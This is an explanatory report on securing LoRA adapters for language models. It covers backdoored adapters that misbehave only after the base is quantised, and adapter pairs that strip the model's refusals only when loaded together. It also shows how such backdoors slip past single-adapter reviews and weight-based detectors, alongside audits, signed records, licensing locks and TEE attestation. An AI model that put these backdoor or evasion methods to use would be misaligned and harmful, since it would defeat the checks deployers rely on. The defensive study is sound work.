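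### Adapters that misbehave only after quantisation

A quantised base model stores its weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit format allows only 16 different values within a group of weights. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2, an error of 0.037. Millions of such errors usually do little harm to the model's answers.

In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to use these errors as a trigger. The attacker supplies only the adapter, without changing the base model or knowing exactly how the deployer will quantise it. The adapted model answers correctly at full precision, but once the deployer quantises the base, it gives the attacker's answer for one chosen class of inputs, with no special word in the prompt.

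The team tested three tasks with five 4-bit methods:

| Task | Attacker's aim | Success at full precision | Success after quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Label unsafe content as safe | 7.33% | 47.67–94.00% |
| Financial sentiment | Label negative news as neutral | 1.33% | 94.33–100% |
| Choosing a function | Call a different function | 0% | 88.00–97.60% |

The honest moderation adapter also made this mistake 7.33% of the time at full precision, so that rate isn't a sign of the attack. Its rate stayed between 6.67% and 10% after quantisation. Simple statistics on the adapter's weights also barely changed.

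Each adapter had been trained with one configuration of each method. The attack still worked in other configurations of the same methods, though its lowest success rate, for content moderation, was about 25%. The success rate ranged from 40% to 78% with 4-bit software not used in training, and dropped to between 12% and 16% with an 8-bit format, which is closer to full precision.

The order of operations also changed the results. A host can quantise the base and then apply the adapter separately, or merge the two and then quantise the merged model. With the moderation adapter, the average success rate was 75% when the base was quantised first and 54% when the two were merged first. Merging first cut the rate to 1.6% for one combination of task and method, but the rate stayed at 98.4% for another. Merging is therefore not a dependable defence, and an audit of one arrangement doesn't cover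 the other.

Li and colleagues propose a paired audit. The deployer prepares test questions with known answers, sorts them into groups and runs each question on both versions of the base with the adapter attached. For each group *c*, the deployer computes

*H_c* = (questions answered correctly at full precision but wrongly after quantisation) / (all questions in the group)

and rejects the adapter if *H_c* exceeds a chosen limit in any group. With 60 questions per group, this caught the malicious adapters in at least 99% of trials for every task and method. It rejected honest adapters in at most 4%.

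Those results depend on the attack being blatant. For the financial and function-choosing tasks the limit was 50%, so an adapter that changed one answer in ten would have passed. A much lower limit might reject honest adapters, since one quantisation method alone cut the honest financial adapter's score from 95.6 to 79.2. The audit also needs questions about whatever the attacker targets. In the function-choosing test, the questions covered only the eight most common eligible functions, so an attack on a rarer one could have gone unnoticed.

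### Adapters that are harmful only together

Users often combine adapters, for example one for a writing style and another for mathematics. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) trained a pair for these two purposes. Each adapter alone improved the model at its advertised task, and the model still refused harmful requests, but it stopped refusing when both were loaded.

Ding tested this on three open models, using two automatic judges to decide whether answers were harmful. On one standard set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was 0% for every adapter alone and between 80% and 100% for the pairs. Loading both adapters triggered the behavior, so the prompt needed no trigger.

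On a harder set of requests, Ding also tested an honest coding adapter with Meta's Llama 3:

| What the host loads | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 5.6% |
| Style adapter | 0.9% |
| Mathematics adapter | 1.6% |
| Honest coding adapter | 16.0% |
| Coding and style adapters | 16.4% |
| Coding and mathematics adapters | 4.3% |
| Style and mathematics adapters | 60.5% |

A reviewer testing each adapter separately would have rated the two malicious ones safer than the honest one. The control pairs show that merging alone was not the cause. Of two existing methods for detecting suspicious weights, one classified both malicious adapters as benign, and the other gave them scores too close to those of honest adapters to tell them apart reliably.

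The attack works only if the user loads the right pair, though a publisher could encourage that by advertising the two as a set. The attack matters most to companies that rely on a model's refusals when they offer it to the public, because someone running an open model privately can remove its refusals anyway.

Approving adapters individually therefore does not vet their combinations, and a public registry can't test them all. A registry with 10,000 adapters has nearly 50 million possible pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. But a company deploying ten approved adapters has only 45 possible pairs and probably uses just a few of them. It can test those few and have the host refuse any other combination.

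### What an adequate record must fix

For an approval to mean anything, the host has to run the arrangement that somebody tested. Here is an invented record for the contract-review adapter, with hashes cut to eight characters:

| Item | Approved value | A change the host would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Weights 4f7a21c8, settings 90be3d15 | Someone edits *α* in the settings file |
| Base model | 4-bit weights e2c6085b | The base's publisher releases an update under the same name |
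| Tokenizer and prompt template | 17d9fa40 and b3385e6c | Someone replaces the template |
| Precision | 4-bit base, 16-bit adapter, applied separately | The host merges the adapter before quantising |
| Scale | 2 | The host applies the adapter at half strength |
| Combinations | Alone, or with the firm's house-style adapter at equal weight | Someone loads a third adapter |

Some hosts download the base model's full-precision weights and quantise them while loading. Such a host could hash the download, find the expected value and then run different weights. The record should therefore contain the hash of the quantised weights or, failing that, the exact quantisation method, settings and software version. Some methods also use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and the record should include that sample too, because Li and colleagues found that changing it could alter the attack's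 success considerably.

Changing an adapter's scale can affect both its ordinary and its malicious behaviour. When the same team halved the strength of its malicious adapters, the attack on function choice almost disappeared, with no loss of ordinary performance. In the financial task, attack success fell from 98.5% to 29.7%, but the adapter's ordinary score also fell by 22 points. A deployer who changes the scale after the audit is therefore running an untested configuration.

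"Combine these two adapters" is also an incomplete instruction. Ding multiplies each adapter's matrices first and adds the results, *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂. In their 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues added the small matrices first and then multiplied:

(*B*₁ + *B*₂)(*A*₁ + *A*₂) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁

The last two terms mix one adapter with the other and appear in neither adapter alone. Two hosts could start from identical signed files and end up with different models, so the record has to include the merging method and the weight given to each adapter.

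The publisher can use the signing format for models to sign the adapter's hashes and name the bases it supports. But the publisher can't know every customer's quantisation settings or other adapters, so the deployer, or an auditor the deployer trusts, has to test the customer's combination and then sign the full record. The auditor should use the publisher's list to decide what to test, not as a substitute for testing, because a dishonest publisher could truthfully list a 4-bit base on which its backdoor works.

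The host must then compare what it has loaded with the record, and again whenever an adapter changes. Red Hat describes how this can fail in vLLM, a popular program for running models. vLLM has an option, off by default, that lets clients load adapters while the server is running. If it is on, anyone who can reach the server can load a malicious adapter, use it and remove it without restarting the server or changing a file.

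Red Hat recommends loading only approved adapters at startup and pinning each by its SHA-256 hash. A comment beside its example command says "digest-pinned", but the command identifies the adapter by a folder name with a version number. Someone could change the folder's contents without changing its name, so something else has to check the hash before the server starts.

### Text labels and Apple's version rule

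Most shared adapters identify their base model much more loosely, using a text name such as meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the settings file. Liu, Zhong and colleagues counted 848 adapters shared on Hugging Face for that model by May 2025.

The base-model label is useful for finding adapters that might fit, but it can't show which weights the publisher used, because the files behind the name can change if the owner updates them or someone takes over an abandoned account. The label also doesn't record how the deployer quantises the base, so an adapter trained to misbehave when the base is quantised to 4 bits can still have an accurate label.

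Apple adopted a stricter rule in 2025, when it let app developers train adapters for the language model built into its operating systems. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers have to train a new adapter when the model changes. An app whose users have different versions of the model needs an adapter for each.

This is easier for Apple than for most deployers. Apple supplies the model, the tokenizer and the compressed weights together, so one version number can identify all three. With an open model, the tokenizer and the quantised weights may come from different places, and the deployer has to record each separately.

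### The cost of changing the base

Strict binding adds work to every base model update. Even a security fix changes the base's hash, which invalidates the approval of every adapter attached to it. Deployers may then put off the update or approve the new pairings without testing them.

Much of the testing is quick to repeat. At 60 questions per group, the paired audit for content moderation takes 120 questions and 240 answers from the model. Writing good questions takes longer, but the deployer can reuse them with the next base model as long as the publisher hasn't seen them. A deployer with many adapters can start with the ones that handle the most sensitive decisions.

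Retraining is harder because, as *LORA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) points out, the original training data may be unavailable for privacy or licensing reasons. Synthetic data may not resemble it closely enough. A deployer who bought an adapter would usually have to wait for its publisher to retrain it, and the publisher may have lost interest.

LoRA-X is an attempt to avoid retraining. It starts by breaking each base matrix into separate directions, each with a number for its strength. An ordinary adapter can add new directions, but a LoRA-X adapter can only strengthen or weaken the strongest ones already in the base. In symbols, its correction is

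Δ*W* = *U* × ΔΣ × *V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain the base's own directions and ΔΣ contains the changes in strength. To move the adapter, the method projects this correction onto the directions of the new base. It does this only in layers where the two models are similar enough.

In one test, the researchers moved an adapter for a visual style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a related image model, Realistic Vision 3.0. The transferred adapter scored 0.332 on a measure of image quality, compared with 0.331 for one trained directly on the new model. This result is encouraging, but the main experiments covered image models from the same families, such as a model and its compressed version. The method also works best with adapters trained under its restriction, so it helps little with the thousands of ordinary adapters already in circulation.

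Like any altered model, a transferred adapter needs a new signature. It also needs a new audit, because a method designed to transfer an adapter's useful behaviour to another base model may also transfer a backdoor. Ordinary adapters have already carried backdoors between Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat.

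## Licensing an adapter to one deployment in software

A signature lets a law firm check that its contract-review adapter is genuine, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. Adapters are small enough to email, and they work with any copy of the right base model. A publisher who wants to sell an adapter for use on one server needs a way to stop copies from working elsewhere, and the cheapest methods use only software.

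### Locks that check the machine

ComfyUI-LMCQ is a small add-on for ComfyUI, a program in which users generate images by connecting processing steps called nodes. According to the add-on's documentation, which appears in ComfyDeploy's *How ComfyUI-LMCQ works in ComfyUI?*, its lock for adapters works like this:

1. The customer runs a node that computes a machine code from the computer's hardware and system information, and sends the code to the publisher.
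2. The publisher chooses a key and encrypts the adapter with a list of authorised machine codes.
3. The customer opens the encrypted adapter in a special decryption node and enters the key.
4. The node checks the machine code. If the code is on the list, the node decrypts the adapter in memory and attaches it to the model, without saving the decrypted file.

The first version of this lock, from December 2024, used only a password and saved the decrypted adapter as an ordinary file, so any customer could have shared the password or the file.

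Knowledge Space's *LoRA Weight Protection* (2026), an unsigned reference page, gives the ingredients of the machine code as

machine code = HMAC-SHA256(graphics card ID, processor serial, network address, disk serial, motherboard ID)

where HMAC is a hash that also uses a secret key. A lock of this kind has several weaknesses, which affect honest customers as well as thieves. The first one below follows from the formula, and Knowledge Space lists the other four:

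| What happens | Effect on the lock |
|---|---|
| The customer replaces a disk or graphics card | The code changes and the adapter stops working |
| The customer restores a virtual machine from a saved copy | The hardware IDs may change, with the same result |
| A cloud provider moves the customer to another machine | The customer needs a new authorisation |
| A thief makes another machine report the licensed machine's IDs | The adapter runs there |
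| Someone reads the computer's memory after decryption | They get the unlocked adapter |

Hashing makes the lock brittle, because a change to one serial number changes the whole code. The publisher could accept any machine that matches on four of the five items, but then a thief would have to fake only four. Hardware IDs are fairly easy to fake. Any program on the licensed computer can usually read them, and the owner of a virtual machine can choose many of the IDs it reports.

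A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is harder to fake because it derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveyed 37 designs that need no new hardware. Some read the values that memory cells take when the computer is switched on. In these, two devices typically differed in 43% to 51% of the bits, while repeated readings of one device differed in at most about 10%. Software can correct the differences between readings and recover the same key each time. But these designs can read the cells only at startup, and a PUF doesn't protect the adapter once the host has decrypted it.

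Merging the adapter into its base model doesn't hide it either. If the base is public, anyone who obtains the merged weights *W*′ can subtract the public weights *W*:

*W*′ − *W* = (*α*/*r*) × *B* × *A*

A thief who subtracts the base weights from the merged weights gets the adapter's whole correction and can add it to any other copy of the base. Rounding the merged weights to fewer bits makes the recovered correction less exact.

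The best evidence on how often such locks fail comes from phone apps that contain AI models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a study in which 41% of machine-learning apps had no protection for their models, and researchers could still extract models from 66% of the protected apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews a later tool, DeMistify, that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps and could bypass licence checks by altering the apps while they ran.

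Extraction is not always easy, though. *THEMIS* (2025) tried to read encrypted models from the memory of real apps and failed with nearly half of them. Some apps used unfamiliar decryption functions, and some extracted models lacked the information needed to run them. But *THEMIS* applied one method to many apps, whereas a thief who wants one valuable adapter can work on it for weeks, and already knows the format if the base model is public. A software lock will probably stop casual sharing but not a determined customer.

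On 29 December 2024, ComfyUI-LMCQ's developers announced that the readable code of their decryption nodes had made the lock easy to crack, and that they had scrambled the code. In March 2025 they added an authentication server that lets publishers change the list of machines, limit the number of uses and view usage statistics. The server gives publishers much more control over customers who leave the lock in place, but it doesn't help against a customer who has already copied the decrypted adapter from memory.

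### K-OTG

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a lock built into a language model's computation. The model turns text into long rows of numbers called hidden states, and its last layer converts these into scores for possible next words. K-OTG scrambles the hidden states just before the last layer unless the user has the right key.

The publisher first trains an adapter on two copies of every example. One copy starts with a secret key and ends with the correct answer. The other has no key, and its answer is a marker that means "blocked". For each request, the server then combines a secret of its own with a fresh random number to generate a transform

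*T* = *P* × *S* × *H*(*v*₁) × *H*(*v*₂) × *H*(*v*₃)

*P* reorders the numbers, *S* changes some of their signs, and each *H*(*v*) = *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ reflects the row. For example, *P* might turn (3, 1, 2) into (2, 3, 1), and *S* might turn that into (2, −3, 1). The last layer would then receive the wrong number in every position. Each step is reversible, so the server can undo them all with the inverse, *T*⁻¹.

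Khan's main formula applies only *T*⁻¹ to requests with the right key, which would scramble a normal hidden state. Khan's proof requires *T* and *T*⁻¹ to cancel out, so the server presumably applies both. If so, they don't change the answer to an authorised request. They also have no effect on an unauthorised request in ordinary use, because the server returns the "blocked" marker without running the model. K-OTG therefore protects a live service in much the same way as a password check.

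Khan tested two small models:

| Test | Model | Original model | K-OTG with key | K-OTG without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference summary (higher is better) | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.059 | 0.257 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.065 | 0.265 | 0 |
| Maths problems solved | Llama 3.2 3B | 94.4% | 66.7% | 0% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Perplexity, or error in predicting ordinary text (lower is better) | Llama 3.2 3B | 25.9 | 31.1 | 1.25 million |
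| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.5 | 29.8 | 988,000 |

Each test had only about 20 items, so Llama's drop in maths amounts to about five problems. Khan compared a trained, locked model with an untrained, unlocked one, so the results can't show how much the lock itself reduces quality. The better summaries probably come from the training. A fairer comparison would use the same adapter with and without the lock.

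The lock slowed Llama from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens (pieces of text) per second and slowed Qwen by a similar 40%. Khan attributes the slowdown to the Python code and expects a faster implementation to reduce it.

Khan tested the lock only with missing keys and with keys meant for another purpose. General questions, coding and maths each had a separate key, and with a wrong key the model gave useful answers to at most 10% of prompts. The threat model excludes anyone who removes the scrambling step, steals a key or the server's secret, or uses a valid key to collect answers and train a copy. A deployer who owns the server can remove the scrambling step by editing the program, so K-OTG doesn't bind an adapter to a deployment that the adapter's publisher distrusts. It better suits a company that runs its own server and wants to control which users get which abilities.

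Keys that users type into a prompt are also easy to share. *Locket* (2025) therefore has the server decide what each client may use, without any secret key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) use keys in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* and accept that a thief with a valid key can reach the protected adapter until the operator revokes the key.

### LoREnc

An adapter can't normally act as the key to its base model because, as *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) explains, the base still works without it. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, get around this by damaging the base model and putting the missing part into authorised adapters. The method needs no training or data:

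1. The publisher breaks each base matrix *W* into separate directions, each with a strength, and removes the strongest few. Call the removed part *L*. The customer receives *W̃* = *W* − *L*.
2. The publisher adds *L* to the adapter's own correction, which gives *L* + *BA*.
3. The publisher breaks this sum into directions too. The strongest become the restoration key, *K*, and the rest become the protected adapter, *B*′*A*′.
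4. The publisher mixes the numbers in *B*′ and *A*′ with a random matrix that leaves their product unchanged. This makes the file look more like an ordinary adapter.
5. An authorised host adds everything together as the model runs: *W̃* + *B*′*A*′ + *K* = *W* + *BA*.

Here is an invented example with only three directions, of which the publisher removes one:

| Part | Strength in direction 1 | Strength in direction 2 | Strength in direction 3 |
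|---|---|---|---|
| Original base, *W* | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Original adapter, *BA* | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Damaged base, *W̃* | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Protected adapter, *B*′*A*′ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restoration key, *K* | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the last three parts | 9 | 2 | 1.5 |

The last row equals the original base plus the original adapter, so the protection does not degrade the model for an authorised customer. Without the key, direction 1 is missing and the model produces nonsense.

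Ahn and colleagues tested this mainly on the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing four directions from each matrix. The base model's CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its description, fell from 0.267 to 0.118, and its pictures became unrecognisable. Five adapters scored between 0.116 and 0.121 without their keys, and the same as their unprotected versions with the keys. The language model GPT-2 answered a prompt with a long series of quotation marks and the word "a".

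On a Samsung phone, running time rose by just 0.22%, although the phone had room for only the middle section of the model. Removing more directions adds more time, and removing 16 added 19%. Sana, a compact image model, needed 16 removed because the dogs and aeroplanes it generated were still recognisable after the publisher removed the usual four.

The team tried two attacks. One takes several adapted versions of a model and works out the base weights they share, and LoREnc resisted it well. The other retrains the damaged model on new pictures:

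| Training pictures | CLIP score of the retrained base |
|---|---|
| None | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 |
| Undamaged model | 0.267 |

Ahn and colleagues describe the last attempt as still far below the original. But it recovered about three-quarters of the lost score after only one pass through the images, so someone with more data or time might do better. An older method, NNSplitter, was much weaker and failed completely after 1,000 images.

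LoREnc has a more serious limitation for third-party adapters, most of which work with public base models. A thief can download the original *W* and attach the protected adapter to that instead of the damaged base. In the example above, this gives strengths of 9, 2 and 1.5, the same as the paying customer gets. A real adapter would lose the part of its correction that lies in the removed directions, but that part is probably small, because an adapter's changes are usually much weaker than the strongest directions in its base. Ahn and colleagues used public base models in their experiments but report no test of this attack. LoREnc makes more sense for a company whose base model is private.

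It also assumes that the restoration keys stay in a trusted execution environment, and excludes attackers who obtain them. So the arithmetic reduces how much must be kept secret, but the keys still have to be hidden. *LLA* (2025) describes a similar lock with its key inside the AI chip, so that the chip serves as the licence. Other designs send the key only to hardware that can prove what software it is running.

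### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a stolen adapter. In Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, the publisher places a secret matrix *C* between the adapter's two small matrices during training, so that the correction is *BCA*. The publisher then splits *C* into two factors, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and releases

*B*′ = *BC*₁ and *A*′ = *C*₂*A*

The product *B*′*A*′ equals *BCA*, so the released adapter works normally for anyone, including a thief. The publisher keeps *B*, *A* and *C* private and can use them to recover the mark from a suspicious copy.

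That is enough to convince the publisher but not a court, because a forger could invent three matrices that fit the same adapter. Oh and colleagues therefore train the adapter with a second secret matrix that never appears in the released files. A claimant has to show that the adapter works almost equally well with either secret matrix, which is hard to achieve after training.

In *SEAL*'s tests, the mark survived further training and disappeared only when the team set 99.9% of the weights to zero, which ruined the adapter. The paper reports no loss of quality, but the average score on a group of tasks involving images fell from 66.9 to 63.1.

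SEAL identifies the adapter's owner, but the publisher may also want to know which customer leaked it, and could give each customer a differently marked copy to find out. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) puts a device's fingerprint into a model's outputs, so that another model trained on those outputs inherits it. This could help when someone imitates an adapter by querying it, which encryption can't prevent. Knowledge Space cites an attack called StolenLoRA that built a working imitation of an adapter with only about 10,000 queries, without seeing its weights.

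### What a licence adds to containment

Suppose the software firm has licensed its contract-review adapter to 20 law firms when somebody discovers the employee's sabotage. If the lock has held, the adapter can be running only at those 20 firms. The publisher has a list of them and can warn them all the same day. Without a lock, there might be hundreds of copies unknown to the publisher. The licence would also have made it harder for an outsider to add a backdoor to the adapter and publish the result as an improved version, since that requires the unlocked weights.

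But the sabotaged adapter is still running at all 20 firms that paid for it, and they probably use it most. If anyone has broken the lock, the publisher's list will leave out the cracked copies, because they don't report to the authentication server.

A licence also doesn't protect a host from malicious adapters. An attacker can publish one that isn't locked to any deployment under a similar name, and a host that accepts unlicensed adapters will load it. To keep it out, the host still has to check the publisher's signature. Encryption doesn't prevent this check, because the publisher can sign an encrypted file as easily as an ordinary one.

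### Secrecy and inspection

The strongest objection to these locks is that they hide components from the people who most need to examine them. A reviewer who can't read the code can't tell an honest lock from malware. In January 2025, ComfyUI (2025) announced restrictions on obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read. ComfyUI's *Standards* now ban it from the official registry because it is "Impossible to review and likely to be malicious". ComfyUI-LMCQ's developers had obfuscated its nodes only days before the announcement, for an understandable reason.

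ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* describes two malicious sets of nodes that users downloaded 790 times in October (the post gives the year as both 2024 and 2025). An automatic scanner detected suspicious patterns in the code, and the registry's staff confirmed the problem and banned the nodes within four days. Obfuscation would have made the patterns harder to detect and the problem harder to confirm.

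This kind of lock can give a publisher, or someone who has hacked the publisher, more access to the deployer's computer than the adapter alone would. Unlike the adapter's weights, the program that unlocks them is ordinary software that may be able to read files and contact a server.

Encrypting the weights hinders inspection less than hiding the program does, because auditors learn little from reading weights. They learn more by running the adapter on test questions, which they can do with a licence. But they must also be able to quantise the base model and load the customer's other adapters. ComfyUI-LMCQ's encrypted adapters load only through its own node, which could make some of these tests impossible.

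One stated goal of LoREnc is to make a protected adapter look like an ordinary one. An auditor might therefore examine the file without realising that the host will add a hidden key, and so test something different from what customers run.

Publishers can answer part of the objection by giving an independent auditor the unlocked adapter under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor tests it in the customer's configuration and signs a record containing the hash of the unlocked weights. The customer's host must then hash the weights after decryption and compare the result with the hash in the record. This lets the auditor check the weights without the publisher revealing them to competitors.

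The customer also has to trust the program that decrypts the weights and reports their hash. The publisher could make that program public and keep only the key secret, as is normal in cryptography. But a software lock uses its key on the customer's own computer, and a customer who can read the program can find the moment when the key is in memory. ComfyUI-LMCQ's developers hid their code for this reason. To publish it safely, they would need to keep the key somewhere the computer's owner can't read it. Until then, a deployer with sensitive data has good reason to refuse an adapter that comes with an unreadable program, even from a well-known publisher.

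## Releasing keys only to a deployment that proves its state

A software lock has to use its key on the customer's computer, where the customer can read it from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent that. It is an area of a computer that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. A publisher can ship an encrypted adapter and send the key only to a TEE that is demonstrably running approved software.

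*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE lets different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. For example, a law firm could process its contracts on a server rented from a cloud company, rely on Intel or AMD to keep the cloud company from accessing them, and still control them itself.

The processor blocks outside software from reading the protected memory, and many designs also encrypt it. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a deployer can run ordinary model-serving software inside it. Intel calls such a virtual machine a trust domain.

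### Remote attestation step by step

The publisher usually can't see the machine, so it needs evidence that the TEE is genuine and contains the right software. Remote attestation supplies that evidence:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware and startup programs hash each piece of software before it runs. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The publisher sends a fresh random number, the challenge.
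3. The TEE returns a report that contains the measurements and the challenge, signed with the machine's attestation key. Intel calls this report a quote.
4. The publisher checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurements and the machine's firmware version with its policy, a list of what it will accept.
5. If everything passes, the publisher sends the adapter's key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

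Certificates link the attestation key to the processor's maker, so the publisher can tell a genuine chip from a program imitating one. The challenge stops an operator from reusing an old quote that the machine produced while it was still running the approved software.

The measurements go into registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. Each addition works like this:

new value = *H*(old value ‖ hash of the next piece of software)

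where ‖ means joining two values end to end. If someone alters the startup settings, the register ends up with a different value. Software that runs later can't restore the expected one, because it would have to find an input that gives a chosen hash. The machine also sends a log of everything it measured, and the publisher recomputes the final value from the log to check that nobody has edited it.

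The measurements describe the software at launch, and they don't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in an approved program. The publisher is therefore also trusting that program to protect the key after receiving it.

### A private adapter on Intel TDX

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a complete service of this kind, built on a rented cloud server. The owner (the software firm in the contract-review example) wants to keep the adapter's weights secret, and the client (the law firm) wants to keep its questions and answers secret. Neither wants the cloud operator to see anything. The base model is public, but both sides need to know that the service is using the right one.

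The service starts from a fixed, read-only image containing the application and the software it needs, and the startup measurements cover that image. The application also reports its name, which the verifier uses only to look up the approved measurements. A modified program that keeps the old name still produces hashes that don't match them.

The owner and the client each open their own encrypted connection and send their own challenge. For each connection, the service computes

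*d* = SHA-512(protocol, challenge, connection's public key, session, role, workload, hash of the startup log)

and puts *d* into a field of the quote that the hardware leaves free for such uses. The role is either "owner" or "client", and the workload identifies the application. Each party then recomputes *d*, using the public key it actually sees on its connection, and releases its secret only if

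signature valid ∧ platform acceptable ∧ software approved ∧ *d* matches

where ∧ means "and". The owner's secret is the adapter's decryption key, and the client's is its input. Each party applies its own policy, so the owner can refuse a machine that the client would accept.

Including the connection's public key prevents an attacker from using another server's quote. Without it, an attacker's server could request a quote from the real service and pass it to the owner, who would find it genuine and send the attacker the adapter's key. With the public key included, *d* doesn't match because the attacker's server has a different key. The attacker can still forward the encrypted traffic to the real service, but can't read it, because the matching private key stays inside the trust domain.

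Some attested connections lack this protection. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) distinguishes designs that tie the quote to session-specific data, such as the server's certificate, from weaker ones that include only a random number. In 2026, researchers reported a high-severity relay flaw in attested connections.

Once the connections are open, each party proves its role with a signature. The owner can then load the key but can't read the client's questions, and the client can ask questions but can't read the weights. After the adapter has loaded, the service rejects a second key, so the owner can't quietly replace the adapter between requests.

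The service also has to use the same files it checked. Model-serving software often checks a file on disk and then passes its path to a library that opens it again, so the file could change in between. Li and colleagues instead read each file into memory once, hash it there and build the model from the same bytes.

### Altered boots and swapped files

Li and colleagues started the service normally three times, and both parties accepted it each time. It answered nine requests in total. They then started it once with a modified application that kept its old name and once with altered boot settings. The verifier rejected both, and neither the adapter's key nor any client input left its owner. In a separate software test, they changed details such as the challenge, role or connection key in the data accompanying existing quotes. The verifier rejected all 18 altered versions and accepted both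 unaltered ones.

Five boots are too few to show how reliable the system is, but repeating them would add little because the hashes either match or don't. The tests confirm that the team connected the parts correctly.

For the file-replacement test, they used a folder in which files could change and replaced the base model's weights at different moments. They compared their method with one that made the same hash check but then let the library reopen the file:

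| When the file changed | Model built from the checked bytes | Library reopens the file |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Same answers as the other method, 180 of 180 | Same answers as the other method, 180 of 180 |
| Before the check | Stopped before answering | Stopped before answering |
| After the check | Original answers, 180 of 180 | Changed answers, 180 of 180 |

The middle row covers 24 processes, all of which stopped. In that test, the owner had already sent the adapter's key, so the check protected the client from a wrong model but came too late to affect the key's release.

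The result in the last row is almost inevitable, because one method never reads the replaced file and the other always does. It is still useful because it shows that a correct hash check can give no protection. A read-only image also solves the problem. When the team made the files read-only, both methods gave identical answers in all 144 comparisons, and all 24 attempts to write to the files failed. A deployer who can lock the image therefore doesn't need the special loading method, though it is a sensible second safeguard.

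They also checked that the adapter affected the answers. A host could load the correct adapter but set its strength to zero. Every hash would still match, but the client would get the plain base model. With the adapter on, the answers differed from those with it off in all 144 comparisons. With its strength at zero, the answers matched the "off" answers every time. The normal service has no setting for turning the adapter off, so an operator can't turn it off without changing the measured image.

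### Accuracy and speed

The adapter extracts hotel and restaurant requirements from conversations, such as the area, price range and number of people. The team tested it on 400 dialogues, calling the model both directly inside the trust domain and through the protected service. The outputs were identical for all 400 dialogues, with every detail right in 60% of them, compared with 62% for the adapter on a graphics card and 14.25% for a base model given three worked examples instead of the adapter. The small difference from the graphics card result could be chance, and it also reflects different hardware and a more compressed model.

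The service took 1.0094 times as long as a direct call, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0064 to 1.0126. This figure comes from 12 separate boots. For each boot *j*, the team divided the average time through the service by the average time of a direct call to get *r_j*, and then took the geometric mean:

*R* = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₁₂)^(1/12)

On average a request took 1.445 seconds through the service and 1.432 seconds directly. The overhead ranged from 2.2% for the shortest requests to 0.5% for the longest. Opening a connection took about 0.14 seconds, roughly half of it for attestation.

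Both measurements took place inside the trust domain, so the 0.94% covers the overhead of the network connection, data conversion and scheduling. It excludes whatever time TDX itself adds to running the model, which could only be measured by comparison with an unprotected machine. Similarly, the 400 identical outputs show that the service doesn't alter the model's answers, but not whether protected and ordinary hardware produce the same ones.

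### Limits of the TDX study

The base model, Qwen3-0.6B, has only 0.6 billion parameters and ran on an ordinary processor. A company reviewing long contracts would probably want a much larger model running on graphics cards. Li and colleagues cite an earlier design, LoRATEE, that keeps private adapters inside a TEE and sends the base model's heavier arithmetic to a graphics card after disguising it. LoRATEE's tests used simulated SGX, so they are weaker evidence about real hardware.

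The service also runs only one adapter. If several owners shared a base model, it would have to route each request to the right adapter and prevent any owner's weights from leaking to another's client. The team leaves this to future work.

The cloud server's platform status was also "OutOfDate", which is a more awkward limit. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel issues newly signed components when part of the trusted platform needs a security update, and everyone involved has to install them. The team's strict policy rejected all six quotes it examined because of this status, so the team wrote a second policy that accepted it. A real adapter owner could face the same choice, since customers can't update a cloud company's firmware. Accepting the status may be reasonable for an experiment, but an owner with a valuable adapter should first find out which security fixes are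 missing.

The threat model excludes side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or memory-access patterns. It also excludes clients who collect the adapter's answers and use them to imitate it. Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned startup software, was off. That probably matters less here, because altered software would still change the measurements and the owner would withhold the key.

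### A sabotaged adapter passes attestation

The sabotaged contract-review adapter would pass every check in this service, because the chip is genuine, the image is approved, the connection key matches and the adapter has the right hash. Attestation can show which code and adapter ran, but not that the adapter is benign.

Attestation makes an independent audit more useful because the client can demand evidence that the service runs the exact configuration the auditor tested. For the TDX service, the auditor would need to test the 4-bit base model with the adapter attached separately, since a test at full precision could miss an adapter that misbehaves only after quantisation.

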